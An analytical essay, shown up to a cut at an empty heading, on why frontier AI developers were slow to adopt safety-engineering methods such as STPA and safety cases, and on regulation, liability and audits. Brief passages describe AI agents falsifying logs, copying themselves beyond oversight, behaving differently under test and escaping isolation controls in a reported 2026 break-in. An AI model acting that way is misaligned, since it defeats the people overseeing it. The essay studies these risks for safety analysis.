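Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers. On 1 November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, then discarded most of them after reading the abstracts or full texts. The largest group of remaining papers dealt with noisy or unusual data. About two-thirds proposed or tested a way of reducing some risk, and only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction,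 according to Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety practice. For example, they compare work on robust classifiers to reliability engineering, and work on safe learning agents to control theory. Kasirzadeh objects that the public focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are already fixing today's systems.

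These comparisons are about aims, but a paper can share an engineer's aims without using any of the engineer's methods. Systems safety also distinguishes reliability from safety, so the many papers on robust classifiers are weak evidence that AI researchers have absorbed its ideas. The selection of papers could also have removed better evidence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers about a single application that offered no broader lessons, and a hazard analysis is nearly always about a single application. They also excluded web forums and most preprints, where much alignment research appears, and they searched before the first safety case drafts of 2024.

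Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. (AI ethics mostly deals with present harms, such as biased decisions.) They mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1 per cent joined two people in the same field. If two groups of similar size paired up at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

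The split is less sharp among individual authors. By the same keyword measure, 51 per cent of those with at least two papers had touched on both subjects.

This study bears on systems safety only indirectly, because it compares safety with ethics and none of its 12 conferences is a safety-engineering conference like SAFECOMP. But it suggests that AI safety researchers work mainly with one another even when a neighbouring group attends the same conferences, which would make their distance from engineers who attend different ones unsurprising. *What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller analysis of 200 AI safety papers, also describes the frontier developers as insular. In its network, a small group of researchers with several affiliations connects the field. Readers were still being asked to help check the data.

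Citation counts might not show whether the two communities have different cultures. Feakins, Habli and Morgan surveyed research on AI safety cases and found that every article drew on safety-critical methods or literature in some form. AI safety researchers still used safety cases differently from safety engineers.

### Safety cases as one term with two practices

Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety researchers adopted the term "safety case" but omitted much of the practice. Clymer's and Buhl's papers recommend safety cases partly because hazardous industries use them. If AI researchers do something different, those industries' experience no longer supports their method. The method might still work, but they would need separate evidence for it.

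Besides the late start of most drafts and the missing argument in one, Feakins and colleagues list other differences from engineering practice:

- **The life cycle.** Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute do discuss the stages before release, but they propose separate parts such as a "pretraining safety case". Feakins and colleagues want one connected case, because separate ones hide how a decision at one stage affects the next.
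- **The organisation.** Hilton and colleagues imply that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models. Feakins and colleagues suggest the reverse, because a more capable model does more damage in a careless company.
- **Fixed rules.** Clymer and colleagues suggest turning safety arguments into hard standards. British regulators use safety cases largely to avoid such standards, so that each operator can argue from its own circumstances.
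- **Risk cases.** Clymer and colleagues also want reviewers to read a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, and that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected them.

People who have read only the AI literature on safety cases can also pick up misunderstandings. Feakins and colleagues cite a paper by Bowen and others, who took British military standards to mean that "testing can stop" once a developer has one convincing safety case. But the Ministry of Defence keeps reassessing equipment until it leaves service.

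The objection about the life cycle is the most serious. If a model learned something dangerous from its training data, a team that doesn't write a safety case until release can only add filters. But researchers at a non-profit or a government institute can't redesign a company's training, so they wrote about the stage they could examine. The objection about risk cases is weaker. Bloomfield and Rushby see a use for counter-cases, so assurance specialists disagree about whether someone should argue against a system's safety.

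Peer review might have caught some of these problems earlier. Feakins and colleagues list 13 documents on AI safety cases, including two company policies, and report that none had gone through formal peer review. They think the likely reason is the short timescales in frontier AI.

They also sketch their own safety case. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. The case considers two dangers under this claim: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The argument for each danger covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons argument, the developer can't remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to prefer answers that people rate highly, then to reason about safety rules before answering.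 Someone with the authority then accepts or rejects the remaining risk. Most of the evidence comes from AI safety research, so the two fields' work can fit into one argument.

The example also contains misunderstandings in the other direction. Feakins and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research as cutting the risk of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but the experiment measured how often models acted covertly in test scenarios. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so the measured rate could fall much further than the risk.

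They also have trouble with extinction, whose severity, they note, would appear to be infinite. They suggest dealing with this by using the British "as low as reasonably practicable" test, which weighs a precaution's cost against its benefit. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any precaution that makes it less likely, and the company could never stop adding precautions. The test works only if someone puts a finite value on the loss. British nuclear operators can do this for a radiation leak, but there is no agreed way to do it for human extinction.

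### Old lessons and models that fight back

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not so new that safety work has to start from nothing. Most of the six lessons they draw from past disasters are about organisations, and one concerns companies that don't want bad news. Risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test which showed that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later rising rates set off the run that destroyed it. An AI company whose model does alarmingly well on a test of dangerous abilities could make the same mistake by deciding that the test was too sensitive.

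Another of their warnings applies to OpenAI's 2026 rule that someone must write a dissent to each safety case. In experiments with teams, an appointed devil's advocate has had little effect when the others regarded the criticism as a formality. Kroll and colleagues think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The rule helps by requiring the training team to reply, but the team can do so without changing anything.

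Nobody needs a theory of neural networks to apply these lessons. But Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about existential risk from future AI, because they think these draw attention away from real systems. That rejection doesn't follow from their evidence, because companies can repeat old organisational mistakes with a technology that can cause harm in new ways.

*Engineering a safer world*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI poses a novel problem. The essay takes its title from Leveson's book, which it strongly recommends, and in 2024 the institute's staff used one of Leveson's diagrams as a starting point for modelling how people might lose control of AI. But the essay points out that AI can "act back" on every level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. For example, a company observes its AI agents through logs, and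 an agent could falsify those logs or copy itself to a computer where the company keeps none. Higher in the hierarchy, AI could help to lobby the regulator.

Unlike older engineered systems, an AI system might try to deceive the people assessing it. A reactor's thermometer may break, but the coolant does not deliberately cause false readings. When analysts have to assume an opponent who looks for the one unguarded route, the problem is one of security, and Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate.

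The difference is easy to exaggerate, because people in older systems also hide things. An STPA analyst can treat a falsified log as bad feedback, whether the cause is a loose wire, a frightened employee or a model, and then add a second source of information that the model can't reach. Gathering evidence for a safety case is harder, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Engineers who fire birds into an aircraft engine to test it don't have this problem. AI safety researchers have worked on it for years, and the older literature offers them little help. Models have already worked around the people overseeing them, as when OpenAI's models got past the company's isolation controls in July 2026.

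### Whether culture is a cause or a result

Safety engineers' habits may come from regulation rather than a more careful temperament. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) cites earlier research suggesting that regulation drives most professional hazard analysis, which is more common in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Some safety scientists question whether certain methods are useful, because so few people have studied how professionals use them. Regulators probably helped create aviation's culture of hazard analysis by asking for the paperwork. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point when they warn that a company can't install a culture like an operating system.

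Money and jobs also account for much of the AI safety community's separateness. Until recently, most academics considered alignment "very fringe", as Krueger puts it, and American government funders had little interest in it. Private donors funded it instead. Transformer reports that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that a few donors fund much of the training for new researchers. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had no obvious reason to exaggerate this concentration of funding. A student who goes from one of these training programmes to a non-profit or an AI company can spend a whole career in AI safety without working alongside a safety engineer.

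The few known examples suggest that bringing in people who know the methods makes a large difference, which would be unlikely if AI companies' culture were the main obstacle. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, led OpenAI's fullest hazard analysis, and Wang went from the UK's AI Security Institute to co-leading the company's safety case programme. Google's reliability engineers adopted STPA because some of them thought it would prevent outages. However, these are all successes, and nobody has a list of the engineers who joined an AI company and had little effect.

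Cultural differences, once they exist, still slow the uptake of assurance methods. Even at Google, most engineers who attended the STPA workshop never used the method on their own systems. The joint workshops of 2018 to 2020 introduced AI researchers to assurance cases without much visible effect on what their employers did. Culture also helps explain why researchers built AI safety cases from tests of finished models, since they were already used to running those tests.

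Separate funding and employment therefore look like the deeper cause. A developer could reduce the separation in employment fairly quickly by hiring safety engineers, but those engineers would also need the power to stop a release. In 1986, engineers repeatedly warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather, and NASA launched it anyway.

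## The view that companies have lacked legal and commercial reasons to adopt the methods

Some people explain the limited uptake by incentives. They argue that companies adopt costly safety methods when a licence requirement, a disaster or the prospect of damages forces them to, and that AI companies faced none of these for most of their history. In older industries, an outside body can often stop a dangerous operation. A British nuclear operator, for example, writes a safety case because it can't run the plant without one. American frontier developers have never needed a licence to train or release a model.

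### How older industries came to adopt assurance

Britain's offshore oil industry changed its methods after a disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform took a safety valve off a pump for maintenance and closed the pipe with a temporary plate. The night shift didn't know this. When the other pump failed, they started the one without its safety valve, and gas condensate leaked out and exploded. Two connected platforms kept pumping oil towards the fire, partly because a manager was reluctant to shut down without permission from shore.

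Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in November 1990 that every operator be required to submit a safety case for each platform. Until then the Department of Energy had both promoted oil production and inspected safety, so the government moved the inspectors to a separate safety agency. The regulations followed in 1992, and from November 1995 no platform could operate without an accepted case. Operators could have done this work earlier, because onshore chemical plants had been writing similar reports since 1984, when regulations began to require them.

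Aircraft software became subject to safety assurance through the existing licensing of aircraft, without first causing a disaster. American aircraft have needed federal certificates since the 1920s, and the young industry lobbied for that system because passengers' fear of flying hurt business. When manufacturers began to rely on computers for important functions, a committee of companies and regulators wrote a software standard, DO-178, published in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, published in 2011, sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would have minor effects and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For 30 of those 71, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

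The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way of meeting its rules, but manufacturers may propose another. Nearly all use DO-178C, because arguing for an alternative could delay certification, and an airliner can't earn money until it is certified. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that such requirements have even helped innovation in aviation by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for what.

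Liability can push companies towards a precaution that no regulator has asked for. Kierans and colleagues cite an American case from 1932, in which a court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty of care by not carrying a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. In 1947 the same judge, Learned Hand, wrote this idea as an inequality. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which:

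B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss, and P is how much the precaution would lower the probability of that loss. Suppose a hazard analysis costs $50,000 in engineers' time and a break-in at a hospital would do $100 million of damage. If the analysis lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 2,000, a court could find that a reasonable company would have done the analysis.

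Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide which precautions are reasonable. But courts do this only after harm has occurred, and the injured party has to prove that the missing precaution caused it. That can be hard to prove when, for example, criminals used a chatbot alongside many other tools. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025.

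### Why a developer loses ground by going first

Suppose two developers finish similar models at the same time and compete for a market worth 100. Thorough assurance costs 5 and delays the release, so a company that does it alone also loses 10 in sales to its rival. The table gives one company's earnings.

| | Rival does the assurance | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company does the assurance | 45 | 35 |
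| Company skips it | 60 | 50 |

A company earns 15 more by skipping assurance whatever its rival does, so both skip it. If each unassured model does an average of 20 in harm to other people, the public loses 40, while the two companies save only 10 between them.

If courts made each company pay for its own harm, a company that skipped assurance would earn 40 or 30, and both companies would do better with assurance. Any expected bill above 15 would be enough to change their choice. Requiring a licence would also work, because the rival couldn't release early either. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework addresses the same problem. It allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI acknowledges the change publicly, judges that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and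 keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

This reasoning applies only to methods that cause a real delay, and a first STPA takes only days or weeks. The obstacle to STPA is more that nobody rewards the work. Google's engineers adopted it without a regulator asking for it, but they used it on services whose outages cost Google money directly. If a criminal uses a chatbot to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients rather than on the chatbot's developer.

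A written hazard analysis can hurt a company in court, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use it to prove that the company knew about the danger. In 2014, American regulators disclosed a General Motors presentation that had advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in their reports, advice that would make it hard to write a safety case.

Liability also deters less when the harm could exceed the company's value. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so the threat of damages gives it no more reason to prevent a $5 trillion disaster than a $500 billion one. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues describe the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American industry's liability at the insurance available to it. But a nuclear operator also needs a licence, so regulators don't have to rely on the threat of damages alone.

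### Whether companies lowered the standard

Heidy Khlaaf, who led OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, makes a harsher criticism. She now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the word "safety" but lowering the standard by replacing the established methods behind it with vaguer ones. Systems in nuclear power and defence have to meet accepted limits on risk, but AI companies choose their own. Khlaaf and West think that talk of an arms race and of human extinction has helped the companies justify lax limits. They worry most that armed forces will adopt models that could never pass the existing tests for military equipment.

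The definitions of "catastrophic" support part of this view. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it causes multiple deaths. California's frontier AI law sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or serious injuries. A failure that killed 40 people would therefore be catastrophic only under the FAA's definition. A company could make up for a high threshold with a strict limit on how often such harm may happen, but no frontier developer publishes one.

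It is harder to show that companies lowered the standard deliberately. Researchers were already calling their alignment work "AI safety" in 2016, before there were chatbots to sell, and they could have chosen the term because they didn't know the older field of safety engineering. But a company benefits from a looser meaning of "safe" whatever its origin, and has little reason to correct it.

In a September 2026 essay, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer admits that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks, and asks Congress for mandatory ones (Lehane, 2026). His reason is partly commercial, since people and governments won't adopt a technology they don't trust. He adds that the recent jump in capabilities has led OpenAI to support some bills it didn't endorse before.

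This is what we would expect if the competition argument is right, because a rule that binds every leading company removes the penalty for going first. It also suits a company that has already paid for expensive monitoring and wants its rivals to pay too. Lehane says he doesn't want rules that entrench the current leaders, and that small developers should be exempt.

OpenAI's past conduct is less consistent. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with President Trump, who has resisted calls for new AI safety rules. The couple may have donated for reasons other than AI policy. Still, OpenAI's position on a specific bill is better evidence of its views than its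 general support for regulation.

### What the rules of 2026 require

None of the three main sets of rules and commitments calls for STPA, FMEA or a safety case by name. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest because it covers much of the same work.

| | Hazard analysis | Safety case | Outside review | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer assesses catastrophic risk by a method it chooses | Not required | The developer describes how it uses third parties | State law with civil penalties |
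| EU Code of Practice | Structured process and risk scenarios, but no named method | Written justification, under another name | Required, with exceptions | Optional way to comply with a binding law |
| White House Accord | Not required | Not required | External auditor | Voluntary |

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch". The law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments.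 They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

A company can meet all of these duties without a systematic search for hazards, because it chooses the method and decides whether the result is good enough. The duty to follow its own framework could also discourage ambitious promises, because a company that writes "we will complete an STPA before every release" takes on a legal duty that its rivals don't have.

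The EU Code works rather like DO-178C. Companies may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Code is a clear route. A company that follows the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* has to:

1. identify risks through a structured process and write scenarios for each
2. model how each risk could lead to harm, and estimate its probability and severity
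3. set criteria for acceptable risk and apply them with a safety margin
4. go ahead only if the risks are acceptable
5. explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions this would stop being true.

A safety engineer would recognise the first two steps as a hazard analysis and the last as a safety case. The Code is less demanding than this suggests, though, because it accepts estimates as loose as "moderate". The AI Office receives the report when the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the Office agrees to the delay, and no prior approval is needed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information or order a recall, whereas British nuclear inspectors can refuse permission before a plant starts operating.

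Some of the Code's smaller provisions are stricter. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests of serious risks, while some of o3's testers had less than a week. Companies must also have independent evaluators test a new model, unless it is much like one already judged safe or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026, after several incidents in which AI models broke into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Newsday (2026) reports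 that participation is also voluntary in an earlier scheme, under which the government can vet a model for up to a month before release.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates the companies agreed on. By 31 December, each company should have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors could therefore start a month before there is a standard to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

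The auditor's task is also narrow. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause, which has auditors assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A hazard analysis is supposed to determine whether the intended controls are adequate. In the hospital example, every control operated as intended, so an auditor could have passed the whole process a day before the dangerous release.

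### How much an audit can establish

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American law that requires frontier developers to pay for an independent audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that this requirement goes beyond California and New York law, but that the annual compliance audits don't begin until January 2028. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the largest single penalty is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. A company that gains more than the penalty by releasing a month earlier would have little financial reason to wait.

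In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. At the first level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them in any way that mattered. Brundage and colleagues think the two highest levels aren't feasible yet.

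They also want every audit to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. An audit of version 4 of the hospital company's model would expire when version 5 came out. To stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, they suggest standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

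Several of these ideas come from financial auditing, where companies also pay the people who check them. Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now promotes AI auditing full time, so he has an interest in its growth. But the distinction between levels would be useful to anyone reading about the accord, because its clause on auditors does not specify how much they may see.

### The lawsuits of 2026

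Courts may have more effect on adoption than the auditors do. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). If a court has to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen, it could ask whether the company looked for hazards systematically and what it did about those it found.

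Eight other state attorneys general had sued in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI replies that it has strong protections for young users. The allegation is similar to Khlaaf's complaint about the word "safety", but it could lead to damages. Neither case has reached a judgment. Both came after OpenAI announced its safety cases in September, so they can't have caused that decision. But Florida had sued in June, and OpenAI could have expected more suits after the break-in.

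### Automated vehicles

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because they also depend on neural networks. The National Academies list problems that a frontier developer would recognise: a car's networks do worse in rare situations, people can fool them with stickers, and nobody can exactly define "there is a car in this image".

Self-driving companies have written safety cases anyway. Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework in 2019, the year after its test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. UL 4600, which followed in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover, including design decisions, risk assessments and tests, without prescribing a particular technology.

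ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers a trained component from its safety requirements and training data through monitoring on the road, and calls for an argument that the component is safe enough for its role. Both standards are voluntary.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and has the same parent company as Google DeepMind, described how it builds a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The case's top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo's engineers look for hazards in the vehicle's hardware and software, in how it drives, and in its daily operation, where a car might, for example, stop in front of a fire station. They revise the case as the fleet changes and assess how credible its arguments and evidence are. Waymo published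 the approach but not the full case, so outsiders can't check all of its reasoning, though they can examine the crash data it releases.

Aurora, a self-driving truck company, postponed its first driverless service from the end of 2024 to April 2025 to finish its safety work, and began the service only after declaring its safety case complete.

Approval rules for vehicles are also more specific than those for AI models. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A carmaker must show the approval authority a hazard analysis, and the regulation lists FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA as suitable methods. The same UN forum later drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that would require a safety case. Under Britain's code of practice for road trials, companies should have one before testing starts. In the United States, the federal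 road safety agency proposed a voluntary programme in January 2025 in which independent assessors would review companies' safety cases.

No American law required Uber, Waymo or Aurora to write a safety case when they began, so legal compulsion can't fully explain the practice even in this industry. But states could take their cars off the road. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business the following year. Other companies could easily see that one accident might lose them their permits or their business.

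These companies wrote safety cases despite incomplete specifications, so missing specifications can't be the only reason frontier developers were slower. Defenders of the technical explanation can reply that cars differ from chatbots in other ways.

One reply is that a car has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions it is designed to drive in. Waymo can limit its cars to certain parts of Phoenix, while a chatbot takes questions from anyone about anything. "Do not hit a pedestrian" is also a much clearer requirement than "do not give harmful help". These differences make a safety case for a public release much harder to write. They matter less for training and internal use, where the developer knows which computers, staff and tools a model can reach, and OpenAI's safety cases start with these settings. A car's domain is also less clearly defined than the reply assumes, because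 new kinds of vehicle appear inside it and the system that detects whether the car has left it may be another neural network that makes mistakes.

Car accidents are also visible, while many of a chatbot's failures go unnoticed. But this mostly supports the incentive explanation, because nobody can sue a company or suspend its permit over a harm they haven't noticed. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face was unusually visible for an AI accident, and a pause, an accord and a lawsuit followed within four months.

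A weaker reply is that the car industry has a manufacturing tradition. Carmakers have had a safety standard for electronic systems since 2011, and many of their engineers know how to use it. But Waymo began as a project at Google, and Uber was known for a taxi app. Both could hire people with that experience, and so could a frontier developer.

The comparison can't show how much each of these differences matters, because cars and chatbots differ in all of these ways at once and only a few companies run driverless vehicles.

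### Promises that went beyond the law

Frontier developers have sometimes promised more than the law required, which legal compulsion cannot easily explain. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Google DeepMind began to require safety cases in February 2025, before either SB 53 or the final EU Code existed. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and its safety cases for training runs have no counterpart in SB 53.

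Some of these promises committed the companies to little when they were made. Google DeepMind's rule applies only once a model reaches a critical capability level, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy in 2026. The companies also knew that laws were coming. A developer that already had a framework could hope that legislators would copy it, and SB 53 largely made existing practice a legal requirement.

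OpenAI's rule for training runs is harder to dismiss, because it can delay the company's most valuable work. OpenAI adopted the rule after an embarrassing accident, as Uber did in 2019, so incentives can explain the timing. They don't explain as well why OpenAI chose safety cases over STPA, since no American law requires frontier developers to use either.

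## What the methods found when tried on frontier AI

All these explanations assume that the methods would help. If a hazard analysis of a frontier developer found nothing that ordinary model tests miss, the companies would have been right to skip it, and nobody would need culture or competition to explain why they did. Only a few people have checked. Apart from OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, the published attempts come from outsiders, who mostly had to work from public documents.

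### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people who handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of the two methods, FMEA and STPA. The interviews took place between June and August 2022. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. The interviewer and the practitioner then spent ten minutes discussing how it might work on a system the practitioner had already assessed.

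The practitioners strongly agreed that both methods would give their work useful structure. Many liked that STPA begins with the people who stand to lose something, and a few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises they already ran. But they expected trouble persuading their companies to use them. Product teams get credit for launches and research teams for papers, so both have a reason to avoid assessments that delay them. One product manager thought a company would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Others wanted evidence that STPA worked before trying it. They also wondered how to apply either method to a large language model, which has no single use and whose functions have no clear boundaries inside the network.

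These are first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. Twenty of the 30 were researchers or advisers and only two were engineers, who might have been less keen on the extra work. Five minutes is also very little time to learn FMEA. Even the paper's own outline of it reverses the detection scale, so that a failure the team would almost certainly catch gets a higher risk number than one it would miss. Rismani and colleagues cite a smaller, less encouraging study, in which Martelaro and colleagues concluded from eight interviews that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning systems.

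### STPA on a sepsis alarm, an insulin system and image generators

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to an alarm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image generators that some artists use to make storyboards. Of the three, only the image generators are much like a frontier model.

The sepsis alarm provides the clearest example of a hazard that model testing would miss. A baby could die because a doctor trusted the alarm too much, or misread it and ordered the wrong test, even if an audit of the alarm alone found it accurate and fair enough. With the control diagram, an analyst can trace such a misdiagnosis to missing training data, a poorly trained model, a doctor who doesn't understand the alarm, or some combination.

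The four kinds of unsafe control action needed hardly any change for AI, but other parts of STPA did. An STPA diagram usually gives each component a fixed place in the hierarchy, and an AI system may not have one. For example, a doctor is in control when the hospital offers an AI alarm as an optional aid, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alert, the same software in effect controls the doctor. STPA is also normally used on machines whose abilities stay the same, so the analysts had to add scenarios in which retraining or new uses change what a system can do before anyone updates the safeguards.

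The image generators had no defined use. "Use of the platform" was too vague to analyse, so Rismani and colleagues narrowed it to making and publishing a particular storyboard. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend that developers pick representative applications. Narrowing the use makes the analysis possible, but the analysis then covers only storyboards, not the generator's other uses.

These analyses required a lot of access to people. For the insulin system, the lead analyst met two specialists every month for eight months. The study of image generators took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

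### Safety frameworks read as a design document

Outsiders rarely get that kind of access to a frontier developer. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) therefore based *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* on what the companies publish. They analysed a generic developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code, which gives the agent a way to change the company's own software. They were most concerned about the company losing control of its code and computers. In an earlier trial of STPA on frontier AI, Mylius had concentrated on the loss of intellectual property.

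One of their methods was System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a relative of STPA for systems that may not have been built yet. Engineers apply it to a "concept of operations", an early document that sets out who will control what. Frontier developers don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with system cards, risk reports and laws. They turned it into a control model with 21 rows. For each row they checked whether the control was complete, with someone to exercise it and a channel for feedback, and whether the people in charge of different controls could coordinate. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

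Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the rules about access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

California law requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to find out who is responsible for them. The documents also name someone who can widen a deployment before an audit, but no one who can narrow one. The hospital company would be in the same position if its release committee could approve a model but not withdraw it.

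The documents also describe rules restricting the AI agent but don't identify who keeps those rules current. Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to work out how this gap could lead to harm without anything breaking. In their scenario, staff grant one sensible exception after another. Because the same set of policies shapes several safeguards, the exceptions loosen all of them at once, and nobody reviews the combined effect.

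Testing the model would not reveal any of these gaps, because they concern the company. However, they are gaps in the company's documents, and Carlucci and colleagues note that someone may be doing each job without the public knowing. Their developer is also a composite, so a gap in it might not exist at any real company. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines have since partly filled the gap about pausing by giving the job titles of people who can stop a training run, but they do not do the same for everyday use by staff.

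The same team also did an ordinary STPA. One entry describes an AI shutdown order that comes too late because the company's procedure for deciding is slow. Three months later, in the September breach, OpenAI's staff took hours to stop a job. The prediction was correct but easy to make, because "too late" is one of STPA's standard headings and almost any analyst would write it down for any stop button. A company would have benefited only if it had read the entry in June and timed a shutdown rehearsal.

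Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their findings because they had no data on how often things go wrong inside a developer. They also say they can't confirm from public sources that the hazards occur in practice. A company with its own incident records could check whether the hazards occur and rank the findings, and it would need to do both to decide which of the 50 gaps to address first.

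### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

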